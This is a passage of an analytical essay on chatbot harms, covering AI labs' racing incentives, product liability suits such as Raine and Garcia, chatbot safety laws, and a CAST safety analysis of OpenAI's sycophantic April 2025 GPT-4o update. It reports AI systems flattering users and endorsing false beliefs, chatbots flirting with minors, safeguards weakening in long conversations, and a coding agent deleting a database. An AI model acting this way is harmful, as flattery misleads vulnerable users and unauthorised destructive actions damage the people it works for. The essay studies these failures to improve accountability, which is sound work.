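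Outside pressure accounts for some of the spending on safety. According to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, OpenAI created its eight-member expert council on well-being after the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into child safety. The Raine family had sued OpenAI that August. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have done without lawsuits and regulators, but the timing fits the two-firm game, which predicts more spending on safety when rushing becomes more expensive.

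Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid scandals. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice can drive away customers and lead to legal claims, and a company with a good safety record may win business from cautious buyers. This incentive is probably strongest when the buyer is a hospital or a bank, which can compare products and has its own reputation to protect. But someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot is unlikely to switch to a safer one. X reported record engagement during the scandal over Grok's images, so a scandal does not always shrink a company's audience in the short term.

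Another defence is that public release reveals faults which testing misses. Mehdi said this about Bing, and Mayor Adams used much the same argument for keeping New York's chatbot online. They are right that no group of testers can reproduce what millions of people will type, but a company learns from a release only if it looks for problems. When OpenAI's investigators were not searching for signs of distress, the company relied on journalists, families and strange emails to its chief executive to learn of it. The argument therefore supports releasing a product gradually to adults who know that it is a trial, with staff monitoring the results, but does little to justify releasing it to everyone at once.

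### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, within days of one another, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such statement came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company promised to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

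A firm that refuses to be the first to stop may still sincerely want everyone to stop, because in the two-firm game a firm that tests while its rival rushes earns 1 instead of 2. It may also just want to look responsible without giving anything up. A company could show that it is sincere by supporting a law that would bind it.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on ways to pace automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

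The charge of regulatory capture is plausible because a large company can pay for compliance more easily than a small one. Mistral made a related complaint to Axios about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". But a rule can help a leading company and still protect the public. The rule would look more like capture if the company helped choose its own inspectors, for example, and less so if the strictest duties fell on the largest developers.

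Gan argues on economic grounds for a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost.

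The 18 months is an assumption, however. Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that companies would race at that speed, then calculated how much slower they would go without competition. The model therefore cannot test whether competition is why real companies move quickly. It also concerns a catastrophic loss of control over AI and leaves out harm to customers.

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects the accord not to slow development, because it contains no limit on pace and no penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would set up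 a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

These proposals are mostly about catastrophic risk. A slower race to build the most powerful models might give companies more time to consider their users, but it would not stop a company from giving an existing model a flirtatious persona. Auditors could do more for users if they were asked to check how chatbots handle long conversations and crisis referrals, as well as the risks of biological weapons and hacking.

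### Whether haste caused particular incidents

We can blame haste for an incident only if we have some reason to think that the organisation would have prevented it by taking longer. We have fairly good reason to think so about Bing's chatbot, because Microsoft wanted to be first, and a few more weeks would have given its staff time to hold some long conversations with it. But they would still have had to think of doing so, and Mehdi's comments suggest that nobody had expected people to talk to Bing for that long.

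The flattering update to ChatGPT is another plausible example of a rushed release. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong, and the company could have delayed the launch to find out what. More time for its existing safety tests would not have helped, because none of them measured flattery. There is also no public evidence that a rival's plans determined the launch date. Competition better explains OpenAI's next decision, which was to go back only as far as GG and keep that version's technical gains.

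New York City released its chatbot too early, but the city had no competitor. The National Eating Disorders Association had no competitor either, and its chatbot went wrong after a supplier changed it. Officials and charities can be hasty for their own reasons, such as saving money or wanting to seem modern, and a slower race between AI companies would not have changed those reasons.

At Meta and X, the problem was what the companies were willing to allow. Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, so another month of testing against those rules would not have identified the flirting as a problem. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly complained that the chatbots were boring, which may reflect competition for users' attention. Such competition can weaken a product's safeguards without bringing its release forward. Grok's image feature was a year old when people began using it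 to undress strangers on a large scale. By then, X needed enough staff to notice the abuse and a willingness to switch the feature off.

Underinvestment is a more plausible cause than haste in Adam Raine's case, although nobody can establish that better safeguards would have saved him. GPT-4o had been public for more than a year when OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A few extra weeks of testing single replies before the launch probably wouldn't have revealed this weakness. Simulated conversations like those OpenAI now uses might have revealed it, and the company could have paid for them much earlier.

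## How the law judges a harmful design

In the two-firm game, the prospect of paying compensation can persuade a company to test its chatbot properly. In the United States, that compensation comes mainly through lawsuits. Product liability law fits the sociotechnical argument well because a court can find a product defective even when every part of it worked as its maker intended. Families have sued OpenAI and the company behind Character.AI on this basis, but courts have so far made few findings on their many allegations.

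### Three kinds of defect

Each American state has its own product liability law. Many states draw on the American Law Institute's summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which describes three kinds of defect.

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands.
- A *design defect* exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.
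- A *failure to warn* occurs when the maker does not give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

A court judges a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with the maker's plans. This doesn't work for a design defect, because the plans themselves may be the problem. If a company sells a table saw with no guard over the blade, every saw may match the plans and still be defective.

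Manufacturing defects are rare in chatbots because everyone who uses a particular model gets the same one. The closest example may be from May 2025, when users briefly got a version of Grok whose system prompt had been changed without xAI's approval. Most complaints concern a chatbot's design or its warnings. A warning generally does not excuse a company that could reasonably have removed the danger, so a notice that replies may be wrong would not automatically protect the company.

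### The risk-utility test

To decide whether a design is defective, many courts weigh its risks against its benefits and compare it with a feasible alternative. This is the *risk-utility test*. One feature at issue in the Raine case is a chatbot's willingness to keep talking when a user brings up suicide. Suppose that a million users do so in a year, and that the company could choose among three designs with these invented results:

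| Design | People seriously harmed | People seriously helped |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | 200 | 900 |
| Ends the conversation | 20 | 100 |
| Keeps talking, but withholds dangerous information and brings in a trained person | 60 | 850 |

Ending the conversation would spare 180 people serious harm but deprive 800 of serious help. It is better than the existing design only if one case of harm counts for more than about 4.4 cases of help (800/180). Many people would accept that ratio when the harm is death, but it is open to argument. The third design spares 140 people harm and deprives only 50 of help, so it is better than the existing design unless one case of help counts for nearly three cases of harm. The company would also have to pay the trained staff, and a court would count that expense.

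The result therefore depends heavily on which alternative the injured person's lawyers propose. The test also addresses the objection that liability will deprive people of useful products, because the benefits count in the company's favour and an alternative that removes most of them will often fail. The main difficulty is that nobody has measured the real numbers for any chatbot.

California's version of the test favours injured people. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused their injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The injured person can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited this second route to products whose safety people can judge from everyday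 experience.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A small Canadian case addressed the more basic question of whether a company is responsible for its chatbot at all. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website before booking flights. It said travellers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the difference. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

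In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, he reasoned, and Air Canada was responsible for everything there. He added that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. He ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

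Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He reached this decision without evidence of how the chatbot worked. It made no difference whether the mistake came from a coding defect, a model failure or an outdated script, because Air Canada had put the chatbot in front of customers and could have checked its answers. However, this was not a product liability ruling, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

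California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that its product did not cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, it was unclear whether product liability law covered a chatbot. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered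 what its characters wrote.

Under strict product liability, an injured person need not prove carelessness, but the rule generally covers only products, not services or ideas. People can still bring negligence claims over services, for example against a careless surgeon or accountant, although Futurism suggests otherwise. Courts have been especially reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it.

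On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarises this as rejecting the company's First Amendment argument, which makes a provisional ruling sound final. For this ruling she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

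Her distinction between an app and the ideas in it works well for features such as age checks and parental alerts, which a company can add without changing what its chatbot writes. It works less well for flattery or romantic talk, which consist entirely of words. If a jury could award damages because a chatbot agreed with someone too readily, companies might train their models to avoid contentious opinions, and adults would lose access to lawful conversation. This is a serious objection to broad legal claims about sycophancy, but a weaker one to a rule that a chatbot must not claim to be human, because such a rule suppresses hardly any ideas.

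No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the case settled in January 2026. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the case as a sign of wider change. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm.

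Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its cash shortage. BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, sells assets to Disney for US$20 million* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to sell some assets to Disney.

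Lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble, but its bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on them. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of an enormous award may not make a small company any more careful than the threat of a large one. When a company goes bankrupt, people with unpaid claims usually have to compete with its other creditors. The technology can also outlast the company that built it, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

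### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims. Four allege defective design or failure to warn, one of each under strict liability and one of each under negligence. The others are unfair business practices, wrongful death and a "survival action", which lets the family recover damages for what their son Adam himself suffered.

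The complaint makes almost the full sociotechnical argument, alleging that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that Adam's death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". The alleged design defects include features meant to create dependence, as well as conflicting instructions about suicide. The family's lawyers say that ChatGPT used to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", while also not encouraging self-harm.

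The complaint is inconsistent about when the refusal rule ended. The lawyers write in one passage that OpenAI replaced it in May 2024, four months before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, and in another that OpenAI removed it in February 2025, two months before he died. The February date would make the change look more like a cause of his growing use, which they say rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. They may have confused the end of the rule with another February change they describe, when OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off a list of disallowed content.

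The lawyers propose an alternative design in which ChatGPT automatically ends such conversations, as they say it did with requests that would infringe copyright. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have done this but weaker evidence that it should have, because ending the conversation may deprive someone in despair of the only one available at that hour, a much greater loss than being refused song lyrics. The lawyers make a stronger argument for alerting parents or directing the user to human help. They allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard intervened in response.

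### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered in November 2025 with several arguments, including that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

One defence is misuse. OpenAI says that Adam got around its safeguards and broke its terms of use, which prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. Misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that trains its chatbot to recognise suicidal users plainly expects to have some, and it could also expect some to disguise their questions. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, says that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

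The argument that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT concerns causation. Under California law, a defect must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only one. If a jury believed that Adam would have died in the same way without ChatGPT, the family would lose. If it believed that ChatGPT turned a long-standing risk into a death, his history would not excuse the company, because a defendant is generally responsible for harm to a vulnerable person even if a healthier person would not have been harmed.

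OpenAI also points out that ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals to outside help. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but a jury applying the risk-utility test would also have to consider whether a design that brought in another person would have worked better.

Finally, OpenAI attributes the harm partly to Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and partly to other people's failure to respond to his distress. In California, a jury can reduce compensation to reflect such faults, so this defence might lower an award without clearing the company. The defence is more persuasive when the user is an adult, because the law expects adults to take more care of themselves than a 16-year-old.

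### Whether a court can judge a training decision

Jurors have no training in machine learning, and they would be judging OpenAI's decisions after hearing about one teenager's death but not about the people ChatGPT may have helped. A small change in training can affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so an alternative design that sounds obvious in court might have made the product worse in ways that no witness mentions.

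However, courts already judge the design of drugs and aircraft with the help of expert witnesses, and the Raines' main complaint is easier to understand than the weights in a neural network. A jury can read an instruction not to end a conversation about suicide and ask why OpenAI wrote it. Experts could also test an alternative by replaying the chats with different instructions, though this would not show how Adam would have responded. The objection is stronger when lawyers claim that a company should have weighted its reward signals differently, because they would have to show what the resulting model would have done.

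OpenAI's later improvements may also be evidence. American courts usually don't allow repairs made after an accident to be used as proof of fault, because that could discourage people from making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. The Raines could try to use later safeguards to show that a safer design was feasible, but they would still need to show that OpenAI could have built it in time to protect Adam.

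### Where the California cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" and paused them all until a new judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings and repeated arguments over the same documents, but a family whose case was further along may have to wait.

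In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither order deals with whether ChatGPT was defective. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three more of its cases to join the proceeding, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two from people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis.

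The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the original cases. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. Adults are entitled to confide in a machine, and many would resent a chatbot that treated every dark remark as an emergency. This is a good reason to let adults turn off reminders or choose a romantic character, but it does not justify features they never knowingly chose, such as safeguards that weaken as a conversation gets longer. Someone in a delusion is also less able to make the autonomous choices that this argument is meant to protect.

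Another case, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the related state litigation did not justify dismissing or pausing the case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling was procedural and did not address ChatGPT's part in the deaths.

### Lawsuits by nine states

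On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on older common-law claims, and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

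Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and they cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

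A deception claim avoids some of the problems the Raines face, because a state can often win by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that its product caused a particular death. But a company can respond to such a claim by promising less, without changing the chatbot. The allegations about manipulation and children's data are more likely to force a design change, if the states can prove them.

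### Section 230 and crimes by users

Internet companies have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects them from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. A chatbot composes its own replies, and the law does not protect a company from claims over content it helped create. A company could still argue that a reply mostly repeats a user's words or quotes a website, so the protection might cover some outputs.

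Stan writes that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The *Garcia* ruling is not an example, because Character Technologies did not seek dismissal under Section 230. An older ruling, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), helps explain why Section 230 may not block claims about design anyway. Parents sued Snapchat's maker after their sons died in a high-speed crash, alleging that a feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case continue because it concerned the company's own design and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

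OpenAI has made a different argument in lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told one woman, who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three such suits, also arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

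American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person may have to take steps to protect that person. A chatbot company has no such professional relationship with its users, and extending the duty to it could discourage them from confiding in its chatbot.

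A widow whose husband died in a shooting alleges that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack. She argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The free speech defense is strongest if ChatGPT only supplied facts available in any library. It would be weaker if the gunman had revealed his intentions and ChatGPT had helped him refine them, because the complaint would then concern the product's contribution to the attack as well as the company's failure to warn.

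### Laws that require safer designs

Legislators can set rules for chatbots before anyone is hurt. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly enough that some general assistants may qualify. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring suicidal users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Besides its disclosure rule, New York also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

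A statute like this makes a court's job easier, because a judge can ask whether the company had the required procedure without having to decide in hindsight how the chatbot should have been designed. But a company can obey specific rules and still leave much of the danger in place. A reminder every three hours may do little for someone who already knows that the chatbot is a machine and loves it anyway, and the duties towards minors do not help a child the company believes is an adult.

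California also considered a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that it could amount to a ban on minors using these products. He had a point, since even a very low failure rate makes some failure foreseeable when millions of children use a chatbot. Supporters could reply that children should not have a companion chatbot until one can meet the bill's standard, but that would also keep chatbots from the children they help.

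Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. It wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. Because this standard requires reasonable care, not perfection, it avoids the main problem with AB 1064. Courts would still have to decide what was reasonable, but they could use the company's own test results.

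## How specialists from several fields investigate a chatbot failure

A court can decide a case while leaving much of a failure unexplained. Air Canada, for instance, lost its case even though no one showed how its chatbot worked. Preventing the next failure takes a fuller explanation, which no single profession can supply because the evidence ranges from training records to medical notes.

### What each field asks

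Suppose a teenager has died after months of conversation with a chatbot. A machine learning researcher begins with the exact model version, system prompt, stored memories, safeguards and any recent training changes behind the replies. With all of these, the researcher can replay the conversation and remove one element at a time to see which replies change, much as xAI did with Grok's instructions.

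Outsiders rarely have this access, so they re-create cases approximately. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), researchers used documented cases, including suicides and psychotic episodes, to simulate conversations with four leading models. They found 51,693 harmful responses in 157,054 conversation turns. The models handled moderate scenarios adequately but did much worse in extreme crises, and they struggled when the simulated user expressed distress indirectly. This method can reveal dangerous patterns in a model's responses, but it can't show how a specific reply affected someone.

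Specialists in human-computer interaction want to know what the user saw and could do, so they need a record of the interface at the time, the hours and length of each session, and the available settings. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents involving chatbots and more autonomous AI agents, and found that a person's ability to notice, stop or undo a failure depended on how the product was set up as well as on the model. When Bing's chatbot declared its love to a reporter, the reporter could close the window, whereas a company founder learned only afterwards that a coding agent had deleted a database. Incident reports seldom record such details consistently, so the researchers could sort cases only into low and high autonomy.

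A psychiatrist looks for other causes, asking whether the teenager was ill before using the chatbot and whether sleep, medication, drug use or family life changed during those months. After a suicide, the evidence usually comes from medical records and interviews with relatives. An earlier illness would not rule out a contribution from the chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes feedback loops in which a chatbot and a mental illness could make each other worse. The paper also warns that content filters may work poorly on the unusual language of some people with psychosis or mania. A psychiatrist could recognise such messages when the filters missed them.

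Organisational researchers ask who knew about the danger, who made the decision and what the company rewarded. They look for emails, launch criteria and performance targets, and interview staff. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviewed past disasters and concluded that people had often known of the risks and not acted on them. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. Staff then changed the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An investigator at a chatbot company would look for similar unwelcome test results and find out how staff responded to them.

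Lawyers ask what the company owed the user and whether it broke that duty. They help specialists from the other fields mainly by obtaining the records and stopping anyone from deleting them.

These specialists can all be right about the same death. For example, a boy may already have been ill, the chatbot's safeguards may have weakened during a long conversation with him, and the company may never have tested long conversations. Safety engineers have a method for combining such findings, which they developed to investigate plane crashes and industrial explosions.

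### How CAST works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) to explain accidents in complex systems. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives instructions to whatever it controls. It bases them on its *process model*, which is its picture of the current situation, and uses feedback to update that picture. If the feedback is missing, late or wrong, the controller can make a decision that is sensible according to its process model but doesn't suit the actual situation.

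On this view, an accident can happen without any part breaking. Leveson argues that when software causes losses, it is usually doing exactly what its developers intended, in a setting where that is unsafe. Before a reactor exploded at Shell's plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014, an automatic system closed a gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The system worked as designed, but it trapped gas whose pressure was already rising.

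*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) divides CAST into five steps. The 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, a teaching example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, illustrates each step.

1. **Collect the facts.** The investigator lists the events without judging them and identifies the hazard. The plane had no mechanical fault. Its crew took off from runway 26, which was too short, instead of runway 22.
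2. **Draw the control structure.** The investigator starts with the crew and adds everyone who shaped their decisions, including the airline, the air traffic controllers, the airport, the company that made the charts and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Arrows show the instructions going down and the feedback coming back up, and mark any feedback that was missing.
3. **Ask why each part's actions made sense at the time.** It was dark, the crew were tired, and their chart did not show the taxi route as construction work had left it. The airline had received a notice about the change but trusted a radio broadcast to tell the crew. The controller was also short of sleep, was covering two jobs alone, and believed that the plane was on the right runway.
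4. **Find flaws in the whole.** The investigator looks for patterns across the parts. Several organisations had relied on the same system of notices to warn pilots, and the airport had no channel for learning that the notices did not work.
5. **Recommend changes.** Each recommendation needs a plan for putting it into practice and for checking later whether it worked.

An investigator looking for one root cause would probably have stopped at the crew, who did not check their compass heading against the runway and chatted for 40 seconds when the rules required silence. Retraining pilots would then seem the obvious remedy, but the next crew would still have the same chart. Safety engineers call the appeal of such explanations "root cause seduction".

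The contrast is less sharp in practice, because root cause analysis has improved. The version used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs now requires investigators to find a cause behind every human error. When Wong and Pawlicki tried several methods on a radiotherapy mistake, this version also found management problems that the original investigation had missed. They report that CAST identified more causes than root cause analysis in published healthcare comparisons. However, a longer list of causes is useful only if acting on it prevents more accidents. Health workers have also found control structures hard to draw.

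AcciMap, a method that charts causes at each level from equipment up to government, is an alternative to CAST. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Only CAST and AcciMap covered the whole system. The researchers preferred AcciMap, but they rated its practicality themselves and took some of their other criteria from the theory behind it.

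### Safety engineering applied to AI

The Uber crash shows why these methods suit partly automated products. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide, although the software had also failed to recognise the victim, according to Kroll and colleagues. They call the driver a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. People are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, so punishing one driver does little to prevent the next from failing in the same way. A chatbot company that relies on users to check every answer puts them in a similar position.

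Most published work on AI uses a related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangers before an accident happens. In September 2025, researchers at MIT applied it to the Department of Veterans Affairs' health software, including programs that advise doctors. They found seven recurring weaknesses, among them feedback that staff ignored or received late, and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for maintaining. The National Eating Disorders Association had a similar problem, because it and its supplier disagreed about who had approved the change to Tessa.

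*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a product built on language models. The researchers treat each change that data scientists make to a model as an instruction, and ask what would happen if it were missing, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too prolonged or cut short. They also found that language models are good at working through this checklist, which could make the analysis much cheaper.

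It is less certain how well the methods transfer to chatbots. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) cautions that the same step may need to be done differently for a simple statistical model than for an opaque generative one. Kroll and colleagues think AI is less novel than its developers suppose, but they base this on earlier disasters and do not test it. Nobody appears to have published a full CAST analysis of a chatbot failure.

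### The GPT-4o update as a control problem

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering is a good case to try because OpenAI and the New York Times have published so much about it. The hazard was that ChatGPT would endorse false beliefs and bad plans because people like agreement. The table shows the control structure that should have enforced OpenAI's own rule against this. The last column lists the feedback each controller lacked.

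| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it had | Feedback missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | OpenAI, through consumer and liability law | Whatever OpenAI published | Notice of the update or of harm to users |
| OpenAI's decision-makers | The launch, through goals and approval | Test scores, A/B results, return visits | The reasons for testers' doubts; a count of distressed users |
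| Training and testing staff | The model, through reward signals and tests | Users' ratings, offline evaluations | Any score for sycophancy |
| ChatGPT | The conversation, through its replies | The user's messages | Whether its advice turned out well |
| Users | Their own decisions | ChatGPT's replies | Notice that the model had changed |

Each group acted reasonably given what it believed. The training staff had seen every change do well on its own, and the testers had no score to support their unease. OpenAI had not yet made problems of personality or tone formal grounds for blocking a launch, so the testers' vague doubts carried little weight against the good results.

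The people who approved the launch seem to have mistakenly thought the update was minor, which is why OpenAI did not announce it in advance. They also seem to have underestimated how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had seen less of this even a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

Something similar happened at Moerdijk, where Shell had test evidence that its catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test, so on the day of the explosion everyone still believed a runaway reaction was impossible. OpenAI's understanding of its users may have become outdated in the same way.

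The whole structure had two flaws. The first was that the training and the A/B test overlapped, because both depended on what users liked. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of a clinic that asks a second physicist to check each treatment plan. If the clinic is overworked, both physicists may miss the same error. A second A/B test of the update would have added similarly limited protection. The other flaw was that the launch process had no way to take useful knowledge into account. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's own attitude back, but it had not yet made this work part of its launch checks.

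OpenAI's promised reforms, especially the new sycophancy tests, address much of this, but a CAST analysis supports going further. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends, then watching for signs that they no longer hold. For example, OpenAI could track how many conversations involve personal advice and ask a sample of users weeks later whether the advice helped.

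The organisation could also decide in advance what would stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has already agreed to treat that concern as decisive. A rule that two experienced testers can delay an update by a week would be crude, but the testers would not have to persuade anyone that their concern outweighs the A/B results. Appointing an official sceptic would probably do less, because experiments have found that devil's advocates have limited effects when colleagues know the dissent is only a procedure.

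### What OpenAI's postmortem left unexamined

OpenAI published its longer account a week after completing the rollout, far sooner than any official inquiry could have reported. The account is detailed about training and tests, but says little about the people in charge. "We decided to launch" does not identify who decided, or whether anyone senior objected. Several other questions remain:

- Why had nobody built a launch test for sycophancy, when staff had discussed the risk for some time?
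- What exactly worried the testers, and did the decision-makers hear it first-hand?
- How much did the goal of bringing users back each day influence the choice of this version?
- Why did OpenAI consider the previous version acceptable, when it was also too flattering?
- Did the update harm anyone, and did the company look?

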